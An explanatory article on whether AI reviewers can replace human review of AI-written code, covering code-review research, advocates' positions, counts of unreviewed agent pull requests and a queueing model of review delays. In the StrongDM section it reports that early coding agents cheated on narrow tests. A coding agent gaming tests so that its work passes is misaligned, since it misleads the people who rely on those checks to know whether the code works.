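# Whether AI review can replace human review of AI-written code

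## What does human code review do, and how well did it work before AI agents?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. The software engineer Michael Fagan formalised the practice in 1976 as a meeting where a group went through the code line by line. These inspections caught defects, but they took so much time and scheduling that most organisations moved to a lighter process, which researchers call modern code review. One or two colleagues now read the change in a web tool when it suits them and type comments beside the lines.

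Coding agents, AI systems that take a task in plain language and write the code for it, produce changes faster than people can read them. Some teams now let other AI systems review and approve those changes with little or no human inspection. How much those teams give up depends on what human review achieved, which researchers had studied for decades before coding agents existed. The newer evidence needs more careful reading because much of it comes from companies that sell coding or review tools, and many of the independent studies use code written in 2025 by weaker models than today's.

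### One change, from writing to release

Suppose a programmer at an online bookshop has to stop customers from using the same discount code twice in one order. She edits about twenty lines in two files. Her tools display the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. She then opens a pull request, submitting the change with a short description of its purpose so that others can check it before it joins the shared codebase.

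Automated checks start immediately and need no human judgment. A build confirms that the program still compiles, a linter flags suspicious or badly formatted lines, and tests check that the code produces the expected results on fixed inputs. Human reviewers have long had this kind of help. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how reviewers at Google saw the output of 110 automatic analysers next to their colleagues' comments. A developer there who wanted to commit a change despite a failed pre-commit check had to override the check explicitly.

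A colleague now reads the diff and leaves a comment asking whether the rule still holds if the customer types the code once in capitals and once in small letters. It doesn't, so she fixes it and uploads a new version. The colleague then approves the pull request, which records his permission to merge it. If the files have a code owner, a named person who must approve any change to that part of the codebase, she needs that person's approval too. She then merges the change into the shared codebase, and customers get it in the next release.

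Two days later the checkout starts to crash for anyone who pays partly with a gift card. This is an escaped defect, a fault that passed every check before merging and showed up afterwards. The team first does a rollback, which returns the running service to the version before the bad release, and customers can pay again. The faulty lines are still in the codebase, so someone then opens a revert, a pull request that undoes the merged one.

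An approval records that a reviewer pressed a button, but not how much of the code they read. Companies have also differed on whether a change needs approval. Google's developers typically needed approval from at least one reviewer before they could commit, while Microsoft's review tool, CodeFlow, let authors submit changes without it.

### The jobs of review

People most often give finding bugs as their main reason for reviewing code. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers from 16 product teams at Microsoft, then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for 44 percent of both the managers and the programmers surveyed.

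Other motives for review came close behind. Reviewers enforce conventions by asking for clearer names, consistent formatting and the removal of dead code. Bacchelli and Bird count this under "code improvement", which 39 percent of the programmers put first. Reviewers also argue about design, meaning whether there is a better way to solve the problem. Seventeen percent of programmers put alternative solutions first, while only four managers mentioned them at all. At Google, some teams wanted most of the design settled before the first review, while others wanted to settle it in the review.

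Code review also spreads knowledge. Only 8 percent of programmers at Microsoft ranked this benefit first, yet all but one of the interviewees brought it up without being asked. A reviewer learns what the new code does, the author learns how the rest of the team writes, and more than one person can then repair a given part. The early employee who introduced review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. The employee also expected review to ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code, while catching bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit.

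Review also records that someone other than the author approved the change. Microsoft's managers wanted transparency, which meant, among other things, that nobody should be able to change the product in secret. Review can serve this purpose even if the reviewer reads very little of the code. This function is easy to overlook until something goes wrong and a company wants to know who approved the change.

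*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a judgment people make with incomplete information and limited time. An approval has never certified that the code is correct. In the paper's survey of 239 practitioners, only 19.4 percent said they would block a human-written pull request over remaining uncertainty.

### What reviewers found, and what they missed

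Bacchelli and Bird compared these expectations with what reviewers wrote. They drew 200 discussion threads at random from Microsoft's review tool and sorted the 570 comments in them by hand. Code improvements accounted for 29 percent of the comments and defects for 14 percent. Defects ranked fourth of nine categories, behind questions and answers about what the change was for. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 dealt with small logic errors such as a wrong condition, six with higher-level problems and five with security.

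They attribute this to reviewers often not understanding the change well enough to find anything deeper. Programmers rated finding defects as the task that demands the most understanding, and 91 percent said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Interviewees admitted that they look for obvious bugs in other people's code. One senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same change.

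This is good evidence about what reviewers discuss, but weaker evidence about how well they find problems, because the number of comments on defects depends on how many defects the code contained, which nobody knew. Measuring a reviewer's recall, the share of the real problems that they report, requires knowing in advance what those problems are. The sample also excluded threads with fewer than two comments, so it left out every review in which the reviewer approved without commenting.

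Human reviewers often approve code without comment. Sadowski and colleagues analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016, and also conducted 12 interviews and a survey. The median change altered 24 lines, and most changes had one reviewer and received no comment beyond the authorisation to commit. Vercel, a web-hosting company, later found that most of its human approvals also had no comment. At Google, the median review took under four hours from start to finish, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in earlier measurements at AMD and Microsoft, and developers spent about three hours a week reviewing.

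All 44 Google developers who answered the survey agreed that code review at the company was valuable overall. When asked about one recent change of their own, only two said that the comments had found a bug. The sample is small, and even that rate would add up to many bugs at a company that commits 20,000 changes a day. Still, the answers fit the Microsoft finding that people valued review for much besides the defects it caught.

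In three open-source projects, components whose changes were reviewed less thoroughly tended to have more defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which handle scientific and medical images. They compared the defects reported in each component after release with its review coverage (the proportion of changes that were reviewed) and review participation (how involved the reviewers were). They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional post-release defects in a component, and low participation with up to five. In the longer version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2016) also examined reviewers' expertise in the code and found that it too had a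 significant link with quality.

The gap between two and five matters because a rule that every change must be reviewed ensures only coverage. Still, these are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned components to careful or careless review. A component that reviewers neglect may also have been written in a rush and tested too little.

Controlled experiments avoid that problem by planting a flaw and counting how many reviewers find it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The code accepted input from outside without checking it, and each participant saw one of two versions at random. In one, the input went straight into a database query, which allows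 SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the attacker types database commands into an ordinary field. In the other, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, to the user's advantage.

The participants did not know at first that the experiment was about security. After the first review, the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and let anyone who had missed it look again. Sixty of the 146 participants (41 percent) still could not find it. More had missed it on the first review, but a significant portion of them found it after the warning. Participants did much better on the SQL injection, where the attack pattern was visible in the code.

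The study was harder than real review in some ways. Participants had no stake in the code and had never seen the project, and Microsoft's developers blamed unfamiliarity for shallow reviews. The change was also about 140 lines long, nearly six times Google's median. In other ways the study was easier. Everything participants needed was on the screen, the flaw took no special security training to spot, and they were warned that a vulnerability was definitely there, which ordinary reviewers are not. The 41 percent figure therefore shouldn't be taken as the rate at which working reviewers miss vulnerabilities, but it does show that experienced people can look at a simple flaw twice and miss it.

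Field studies disagree about whether code review improves security. Braz and colleagues cite work on both sides. Thompson and Wagner studied more than three thousand open-source projects and concluded that review reduces security bugs. Meneely and colleagues studied Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, and their findings contradict the idea that more reviews and reviewers make software safer. Only about 1 percent of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws.

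### Three meanings of "replacing human review"

People who argue about whether AI can replace human review often mean different things by "human review". Strictly, it means that a person other than the author reads the diff before it merges. That person reads the change, looks for defects and decides whether to approve it, and a team can hand any one of these tasks to AI while people keep doing the others.

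Replacing the search means relying on an AI reviewer, an AI system that examines a change and comments on it, to find the faults that a colleague would otherwise look for. This is the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers can plant flaws or collect known ones and compare the share the AI finds with the share a person finds. The experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that human reviewers fall well short of finding every flaw.

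If AI approval replaces human approval, a pull request can merge without any person approving it. Whether the AI reviewer is excellent or poor, the record no longer names a person who approved the change.

If AI replaces human reading, no person looks at the code before it goes into use. Reviewers then have to find another way to learn what they used to learn from the diff, or do without it, no matter how good the AI is at finding bugs. Human approval doesn't guarantee human reading, since a busy colleague may approve a change just because the automated checks passed. People can also still read code when changes don't need prior approval. Some open-source projects, for example, long let trusted members commit first and had others review the change afterwards.

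### The possible arrangements

The table's rows are ordered from the most human reading to the least. In every row, the author of the change may be a person or an author agent, which is an AI system that writes the change and opens the pull request. Automated checks can also run in every row.

| Arrangement | Who searches for defects | Who approves | Does a person read the diff before it merges? |
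|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of everything | A person | A person | Yes, always |
| Human review with AI comments | A person and an AI reviewer | A person | Yes, always |
| Human sign-off on an AI review | An AI reviewer | A person | Perhaps; the approval doesn't show it |
| Risk-based triage: the team sorts changes by estimated risk | An AI reviewer, plus a person for risky changes | An AI reviewer for low-risk changes, a person for the rest | Only the risky ones |
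| AI approval with later human reading | An AI reviewer, then people | An AI reviewer | No; people read some or all changes after the merge |
| AI approval alone | An AI reviewer | An AI reviewer | No |
| No review | Automated checks, if there are any | Nobody | No |

One company may use several of these at once, say the first row for its payment system and the last for an internal prototype. The practice in the bottom row is older than coding agents, and some human-written code is still handled that way. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,574 human-written pull requests in fairly popular public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had also received AI-written ones. It found no review for 34.5 percent. Of those that were reviewed, just over half were reviewed only by AI, so these projects no longer show clearly how purely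 human review works.

The benefit in the top row is also smaller when an agent writes the code. After a colleague reviews a person's change, two people know the code by the time it merges. If an agent writes the change and the person who set the task reads the diff, only one person has seen the code, even though the pull request has had its human review.

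## Who wants human review removed, who wants it kept, and why?

The dispute is about what people should still do when AI reviews code. Some advocates want people to read nothing, some want them to read only the risky changes, some want a person to approve every change, and some want a person to read every line. Almost nobody objects to AI reviewers commenting on code.

### People should not read the code

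StrongDM, which makes access-management and security software, has gone furthest toward removing human review. On 6 February 2026 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, published *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, which sets two rules: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People at StrongDM write specifications and describe what users should be able to do. Agents write the code, and the company judges it by how it behaves when it runs.

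McCarthy bases his case on a change he dates to late 2024, after Anthropic released the second version of Claude 3.5. Before that, an agent working on one program for a long time piled up misunderstandings and small errors until the program collapsed. With the newer model, he writes, long runs began to accumulate correct work instead. If he is right, requiring a person to read each change slows a process that mostly corrects itself. He admits that the rule began as a hunch and that early results were poor, partly because the agents cheated on narrow tests. StrongDM responded by adding harder checks, which it often keeps outside the codebase, and did not bring back human review.

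Martin Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that agents can serve every stated goal of code review at lower cost and higher volume. He calls it a dead end to let agents write the code while people remain the mandatory reviewers. One goal of code review at Google, however, was that more than one person should know each piece of code, and an agent that can explain the code on request doesn't give a team a second person who already knows it.

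Ankit Jain, who runs the developer-tools company Aviator, argued against code review in *How to Kill the Code Review* (March 2026). He wrote that even when people wrote all the code, reviewers skimmed 500-line diffs and approved them unread, and that teams had shipped software for decades without line-by-line review. The editor of Latent Space, the newsletter that ran the article, wrote that he was "not there yet", even though he had just released an AI review tool. Three weeks later, Jain published a follow-up on what he had got wrong and right. In a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, he said that replacing line-by-line review takes more than an AI reviewer. A team also has to preserve the decisions behind the implementation, turn recurring review comments into automated checks, and compare the evidence with what the change was meant to do.

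### People should read only risky changes

Vercel distinguishes alignment, which means agreeing on what to build and how, from verification, which means confirming that the result works. A pull request can involve both, but according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, most changes to a mature codebase need only verification, which AI handles well. In the company's largest codebase, an AI model therefore labels each pull request as high or low risk. An agent can approve changes to styling or documentation, but a person must still approve changes to areas such as authentication, payments and security.

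The company's best argument is that it gave up very little. Fifty-two percent of its earlier human approvals had no comment, and people had approved 18 percent of pull requests in under five minutes. In the article's words, "mandatory review was already theater", and reviewers who no longer have to approve trivial changes can spend their time on dangerous ones. The figures don't quite prove that, because a reviewer can read a change carefully, learn how it works, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a similar practice on a smaller scale at another software company.

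The software engineer and author Addy Osmani reaches much the same view from his own work with agents. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (August 2026), he writes that people can't realistically read everything agents now produce. He wants them to read where the risk is highest, where automated checks break down, and where a change might make the code harder to maintain. He also wants people to settle the purpose and design before the agents start, and a person to be responsible for whatever ships. He says he once merged a feature because its tests passed, and a couple of days later he couldn't explain how it worked.

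In *Agentic Code Review* (June 2026), Osmani warned that the right approach depends on the developer's circumstances. A solo developer with no users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old application have different problems, and some of this dispute comes from one group giving advice to the other.

Both camps could quote Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about coding agents. In March 2026 he told developers not to open pull requests with code they hadn't reviewed themselves (Willison, 2026). In August he wrote that looking over every line has never been the most effective way to check a change (Willison, 2026). The two statements are consistent because the March advice is about the author's duty to be confident that the code works before asking for a colleague's time. An author can gain that confidence by reading every line or by testing the change by hand.

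### AI may review everything, but a person must approve

GitHub, whose site popularised the pull request, argues in *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) that the developer who presses "Merge" is accountable for the code, even when a model wrote part of it. On this view, a pull request records that a person was willing to take responsibility for the change. That person should understand the code and make sure it meets the team's standards, whoever or whatever wrote it.

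The article gives AI the repetitive part of review, such as spotting typos, unused arguments, inconsistent names and familiar security mistakes. It leaves people to teach junior colleagues, decide whether the company should build a feature at all, and weigh architectural trade-offs, such as whether to split a service in two. GitHub based this partly on interviews in which developers said, among other things, that they examined AI-written diffs as closely as anyone else's. GitHub doesn't say how many developers it interviewed, and its list of what AI can't do describes the models of 2025. GitHub itself expected AI to understand product context soon. The argument about ownership is less dated because it doesn't depend on how good the models are.

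GitHub also overstates how firmly the merge button enforced this rule. The article says that the button would not light up without another developer's approval, but projects can choose to merge without approval, and those that Duma and colleagues examined often did.

Greg Foster, who builds an AI review tool at Graphite, argued in 2025 that such tools would likely never replace an engineer's sign-off. He says much of what a reviewer needs to know is never written down, such as how the product plan changed after a meeting with an important customer. He adds that after an outage, the team looks at who wrote the change and who approved it, and someone has to be able to say that they reviewed it and missed the bug. Foster would treat AI review as a smarter automated check that runs early, with a colleague still making the decision.

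Anthropic also left approval to humans when it launched a paid AI reviewer on 9 March 2026. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that look for bugs in a pull request and rank them by severity, but do not approve it. Anthropic called approval "still a human call".

GitHub and Foster both want the approver to understand the change, but a team can technically follow their rule even if the approver only glances at the AI reviewer's summary.

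### People should read every line

Dex Horthy went back to human review after trying to do without it. His company, HumanLayer, stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025, the same month McCarthy's team started work at StrongDM. Horthy gave his reasons for the reversal at the AI Engineer World's Fair in *Why Software Factories Fail* (2026). He said that a team that works this way for months eventually runs into a fault that no agent can fix. Someone then has to work through code that nobody has read for months while the site is down and users are angry.

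In an interview for Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy says that coding models have no intuition for which shortcuts will cause trouble later, and he blames the way developers train them. In a typical exercise, the model gets a real bug from an open-source project, without the human fix or the tests that go with it. It writes its own fix and earns a reward only if the old tests and the hidden new ones all pass. Nothing lowers the reward if the fix makes the program harder to change later. Bad design often causes a team no trouble for months, and by then it is very hard to trace the problem back to one decision and correct the model for it.

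Horthy thinks AI reviewers miss the same problems as the models that write the code, because a model that knew what good code looked like would probably have written it in the first place. That doesn't quite follow, since people often notice faults in a finished draft that they would have made themselves, and a reviewer has only one job. Horthy still accepts that AI reviewers can raise the minimum standard of code.

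He wants to make code easier to review by having people and agents first agree on the desired behaviour, the architecture and the layout of the program. The reviewer then only has to check decisions the team has already made. He estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, which makes it feasible to read every line. He says the real problem for teams that feel overwhelmed by pull requests is that too many of them are bad.

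He admits he can't prove that models make codebases worse over time, because no good benchmark measures it, and he accepts that future models may solve the problem. McCarthy and Horthy ran similar experiments but reached opposite conclusions, and neither gives defect rates from his own codebase.

### What the advocates sell

Several of these advocates sell something that fits their advice. GitHub, Anthropic and Graphite sell AI reviewers, and all three give them a role that leaves the customer's engineers in charge. Vercel used its own agent and AI model gateway. HumanLayer sells a workspace for the kind of planning Horthy recommends, and Aviator sells tools for managing code changes. StrongDM mainly sells security software, although its AI team also promotes tools it has built. Monperrus is an academic.

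These interests don't show which advocates are honest. Foster could presumably sell more reviews by claiming that they replace people, but he says they don't. Still, almost everyone who argues for reading every line also has a product to sell, and the case for reading nothing comes mainly from people reporting on their own systems.

### A causal theory from 3,100 documents

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked for the causes of these disagreements in a much larger body of writing. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, had first tried to measure how people review agents' pull requests on GitHub. Agent-written changes got more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counted as a reviewer, but less if that developer counted as the author. Both definitions were reasonable, so the team decided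 that it needed a theory of causes before it could interpret such counts.

The researchers collected 31,079 discussion threads from 43 Reddit forums and 7,630 web articles. They paired each web search with its opposite to avoid favouring one side. A language model removed documents that weren't really about code review, and the researchers drew a random sample of 3,100 from the remaining documents dated 2025 or 2026. Three AI annotators then gave passages short labels, each supported by a word-for-word quotation. One looked for ways AI might damage review, another looked for ways it might strengthen it, and the third was neutral. They produced 4,838 labels from 2,669 of the documents. The researchers built their theory from these labels largely by hand, after an automated attempt produced 15,029 shallow and overlapping causal claims.

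The theory has 26 factors and 67 causal links between them. Many of the links involve review depth, the attention a reviewer gives to a change. Agents produce more code than before, so reviewers have more to read and start to skim. AI-written code also tends to look polished, which makes reviewers less careful, although those who distrust it read more closely. No person formed the intention behind the code, so the reviewer has nobody to ask why it works as it does.

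Reviewers who skim learn less about the code, which can make them worse at the next review. The team also builds up comprehension debt, the gap between the code it runs and the code its members understand. Agarwal and colleagues add that this debt can grow even when reviewers pay close attention, if they look only at a change's purpose and architecture and leave the line-by-line review to AI. Reviewing at a higher level may therefore not be enough for people to maintain their understanding of the code.

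Practitioners disagree about three of the links: whether automated review improves code quality, whether it improves security, and whether review policies slow changes down. According to the theory, a policy that sends only important changes to people reduces waiting, while one that sends them every change increases it.

In these terms, Vercel's rule gives reviewers fewer changes to read so that they can read the rest more closely, and Horthy's planning gives them the intention behind a change, which they would otherwise have to reconstruct. StrongDM removes the reviewers' load entirely, but people also lose whatever they learned from reading the code. If a rule only requires human approval, the approver decides how closely to review.

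Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory for others to test. Their material over-represents enthusiastic early adopters and includes vendors' marketing, and AI may have written some of it. A link in the theory means that practitioners claim one thing causes another, and the claim isn't made true by how many documents repeat it.

### What each side would have to show

Anyone who wants less human review needs to show that review is the bottleneck in software development. Engineering leaders increasingly believe it is. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an industry newsletter, reports that directors began talking early in 2026 about the bottleneck moving from coding to review. But if finished changes mostly wait for testing or for a decision about what to build, removing the reviewer saves little time. Horthy, for his part, would have to show that better planning shortens review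 enough for people to keep up.

Advocates of AI review also have to show that it misses no more serious faults than human review does. Many correct but trivial comments wouldn't show this, because one missed security hole can outweigh them all. The fair comparison is with the human reviewers teams actually have, who often approve code without comment and sometimes miss a simple flaw twice, so people who want to keep human review can't just assume that it catches serious faults.

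McCarthy and Monperrus would need evidence that a team can still repair and redirect its software after months without reading the code, including when the agents fail. Their opponents would need to show that reviewers gain the understanding needed to do this from reading AI-written changes, and that they keep reading closely as the number of changes grows.

Someone also has to remain accountable. A company could make one person accountable for a whole automated system, as a manager is for other people's work, but that person would need enough knowledge and control to prevent harm. GitHub and Foster would have to show that an approver's name on a change means more than that someone clicked "approve".

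## How much AI-written code is merged without a person reading it?

Nobody can measure this directly, because reading a diff leaves no record. Instead, researchers count the comments people leave on public pull requests, and pollsters ask engineers what their teams do. In popular public projects in 2025, more than three quarters of the agent-written pull requests that maintainers merged had no recorded comment from a person. In a survey of engineers in late 2026, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges.

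### Comments in popular public projects

Duma and colleagues counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset that other researchers assembled in 2025. Of these pull requests, 20,621 (61.4 percent) had no recorded review of any kind.

The other 12,975 pull requests had at least one review. AI agents were the only reviewers of 7,625 (58.8 percent of those reviewed), people were the only reviewers of 1,316 (10.1 percent), and both reviewed the remaining 4,034 (31.1 percent). The paper's text gives 40.34 percent for this last group, which is an error; its table has the correct figure. In all, people left visible reviews on 5,350 pull requests, about 16 percent of the total.

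A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell a silent approval from no review. They warn that maintainers may have looked at the code without leaving a trace. Silent approvals were already normal at Google before coding agents existed.

A comment doesn't prove that someone read the code either. Of the 11,118 human comments on these pull requests, 28 percent were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, and 7 percent dealt with automated checks. The other 65 percent included detailed criticism, but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The researchers tried to separate the detailed comments from the brief ones but couldn't do it reliably.

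### How many of these changes went in

Duma and colleagues don't report how many of the pull requests were merged. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that projects had merged 24,014 of the same 33,596 pull requests, or 71.5 percent. At least 18,664 of the merged pull requests, or 78 percent, had no human comment, since only 5,350 of the 33,596 had one.

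The same arithmetic gives at least 11,039 merged pull requests with no recorded review from a person or an AI. At most 7,625 were merged with only an AI review. In these projects, agent-written code was therefore merged more often with no recorded review than with an AI review alone.

Projects also rejected much of the code that only AI had reviewed. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that, among 3,109 agent-written pull requests, projects merged 45.2 percent of those with only AI reviews and 68.4 percent of those with only human reviews. They blame the lower rate on noisy AI comments, though maintainers may also have skipped reviewing changes that nobody wanted. Ehsani and colleagues sorted 562 rejected pull requests by hand and found that 228 had closed without meaningful human involvement. Counting every pull request without human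 review as merged would therefore seriously overestimate how much unread code is in use.

The overall figures for 2025 largely reflect how developers used OpenAI's Codex, which opened nearly two thirds of the 33,596 pull requests. Projects merged 83 percent of Codex's pull requests, compared with 43 percent of those from GitHub's Copilot. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) checked 364 merged agent pull requests by hand for a round of feedback or commits added by a reviewer. They found neither in 288 of them (79 percent). Human involvement of this kind was visible in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but only one of 167 from Codex. Some developers may, however, have read Codex's diffs before opening a pull request.

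Unapproved pull requests can also be merged less often when an agent wrote them than when a person did. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests in five projects, where nearly all the agent work came from an agent called Devin. Among pull requests that no other account had approved, 12 percent of the agent-written ones were merged, against 61 percent of the human-written ones. In most of those human cases, the developer merged their own change. In one project, crewAI, the same deletion was merged when a person submitted it but stalled when a bot account did. Whether an agent's change can skip approval may depend partly on whose account it uses, since a developer who can merge their own work can presumably merge an agent's work submitted in their name.

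### The same projects, with human authors

Many agent-written changes went without human review, but so did a similar share of human-written changes in the same projects. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 agent-written pull requests with a sample of human-written ones from those projects. AIDev's makers had chosen the human-written sample to resemble the agents' changes. People took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human-written ones. The agent-written pull requests were slightly more likely to have some review, 71 percent against 65 percent.

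Among reviewed pull requests, people were the only reviewers of 25 percent of the human-written ones but only 8 percent of the agent-written ones. When people commented on an agent's change, 26 percent of their comments were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes. A developer who writes "fix the failing test" is supervising the agent but may not have read the code. Some reviewers do put in effort, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds when the code was AI-generated.

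### Review by someone else

Agarwal and colleagues distinguished review coverage, here the share of merged pull requests with any human review, from independent review, which requires a person other than the author. Most of these counts don't make that distinction. In the figures below, the developer who started an agent counts as the author of its code.

The researchers drew 3,000 public projects at random from 16,317 that had at least ten stars and had received both agent-written and human-written pull requests between May and November 2025. They could still find 2,860 of the projects, and collected each one's full history up to February 2026. The table gives the average across projects for merged pull requests, with every project weighted equally.

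| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Review coverage was nearly equal for agent-written and human-written changes, but someone other than the author took part in about 25 percent of the agent-written changes, compared with 48 percent of the human-written ones. Counting the developer who asked the agent for the change as an independent reviewer would raise the agents' figure to 65.5 percent. The value of that developer's involvement depends on whether they read the diff or only checked that the program did what they had asked for.

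The share of all merged agent-written pull requests with no human review also fell quickly, from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, slightly below the steady rate of about 14 percent for human-written ones. These figures are lower than the table's because they describe the end of the period and because large projects count for more. The share of projects that merged all their agents' work unreviewed fell from 34 to 13 percent. Independent review grew much less, so most of the drop seems to come from developers reviewing what their own agents wrote.

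Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend toward more review with a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents' code. Both could be happening if people now look at more pull requests but spend less time on each.

In projects that sometimes skipped human review, 69 percent of agent-written changes to tests were merged without it, compared with 41 percent of changes that reorganised existing code and 25 percent of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that teams choose what to review by how risky it seems. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, because a team that reads less code depends more on its tests.

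The 12 percent is far below the 84 percent of agent-written pull requests on which Duma and colleagues found no human comment, but the two studies used different samples. Duma and colleagues included pull requests that were never merged and used 2025 data, much of it from Codex. Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged changes, included smaller projects, and followed them into 2026. Their study is the better guide to recent practice in public code, though its data end in February 2026 and cover only projects that already use agents.

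### What engineers at companies report

The best-known recent figures for companies come from a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported the results for VentureBeat in November. Forty-seven percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

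By the respondents' account, most of these organisations use AI review in addition to human review, so the 47 percent is not the share of companies that have given up human review. In the same survey, 82 percent said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges, so many of the respondents must use both. Seventy-four percent said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

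The quality of that human review is more doubtful. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Fifty-eight percent said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. A change can therefore count as manually reviewed in this survey even if nobody followed it line by line.

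Other surveys give different figures because they ask different questions. In an earlier survey of 500 engineering leaders that LeadDev ran with the software-delivery company Harness, 57 percent had a person review every line of AI-generated code, according to Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026). LeadDev described the same 57 percent as organisations that require full manual review, a rule that teams may not always follow. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked more than 1,100 developers about their own habits, and only 48 percent said they always verified AI code before committing it. In a survey by the testing company TestMu, which TechRadar reported, 55 percent of teams used manual review.

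Some companies say publicly that they merge changes without human review. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship that way, and Vercel puts the share in its largest codebase at 58 percent. Both companies sell AI products and are probably not typical.

AI review is widespread. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on the site. Its usage has grown tenfold since its launch in April 2025, and more than 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. GitHub describes the tool as a first pass, but these figures don't show whether a person also read the changes.

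Company records would answer this question better than surveys, but few are public. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers for its *AI Engineering Report 2026*. According to Hyrax (2026), another vendor, the report found that merges with no review had risen by 31.3 percent. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 13 percent of merges or from 40 to 53 percent.

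### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

A study of GitHub counts pull requests, while a survey counts people. If 47 percent of respondents work somewhere that relies on agents to check their own code, the code checked this way could be nearly all of the code at one company and a few scripts at another. A developer who uses an agent heavily can add thousands of pull requests to a public dataset but fills in a survey only once.

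Some public projects have one maintainer and nobody else to ask for a review, while a company usually has colleagues available and may have auditors or customers who expect a second person's approval. A company's reviewers can also discuss a change in a meeting or chat channel, and a researcher reading the pull request would not see that discussion.

Counts of comments understate how often people read the code, because they miss anyone who reads without commenting. Survey answers probably overstate it, since respondents may describe the official rule or count a quick skim as a review. Many companies couldn't check those answers against their own records. In the LeadDev survey, 24 percent of respondents said their organisations track no code review metrics.

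## Is human review really what slows software delivery down?

Several studies find that review takes longer once a team's developers use AI heavily, but none shows that removing human review would get much more useful software to users. Engineers are also divided, with 45 percent in LeadDev's survey calling review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

### How a queue forms

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and authors open 8 a day on average. Some changes will still have to wait, because they arrive in bunches and some take much longer to review than others. If none arrive on Monday and fifteen arrive on Tuesday, the reviewers can't finish them all that day, even though they had nothing to review on Monday.

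Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for the simplest case. If reviewers can handle μ changes a day and λ changes arrive, the mean time from opening a change to finishing its review is 1/(μ − λ) days. Multiplying that time by λ gives the average number of unfinished changes. The table shows the results when μ is 10.

| Changes arriving per day | Mean time until review is finished | Mean number of changes waiting or under review |
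|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

In every row, the review itself takes a tenth of a day on average, and the rest of the time is waiting. Going from 8 changes a day to 9.5 is only a 19 percent increase, but it quadruples the delay. A team that was keeping up with reviews can therefore face long delays soon after its developers start using agents, even if the new changes are no harder to review. At 12 changes a day, the backlog grows by about two changes every day, or 40 after 20 working days.

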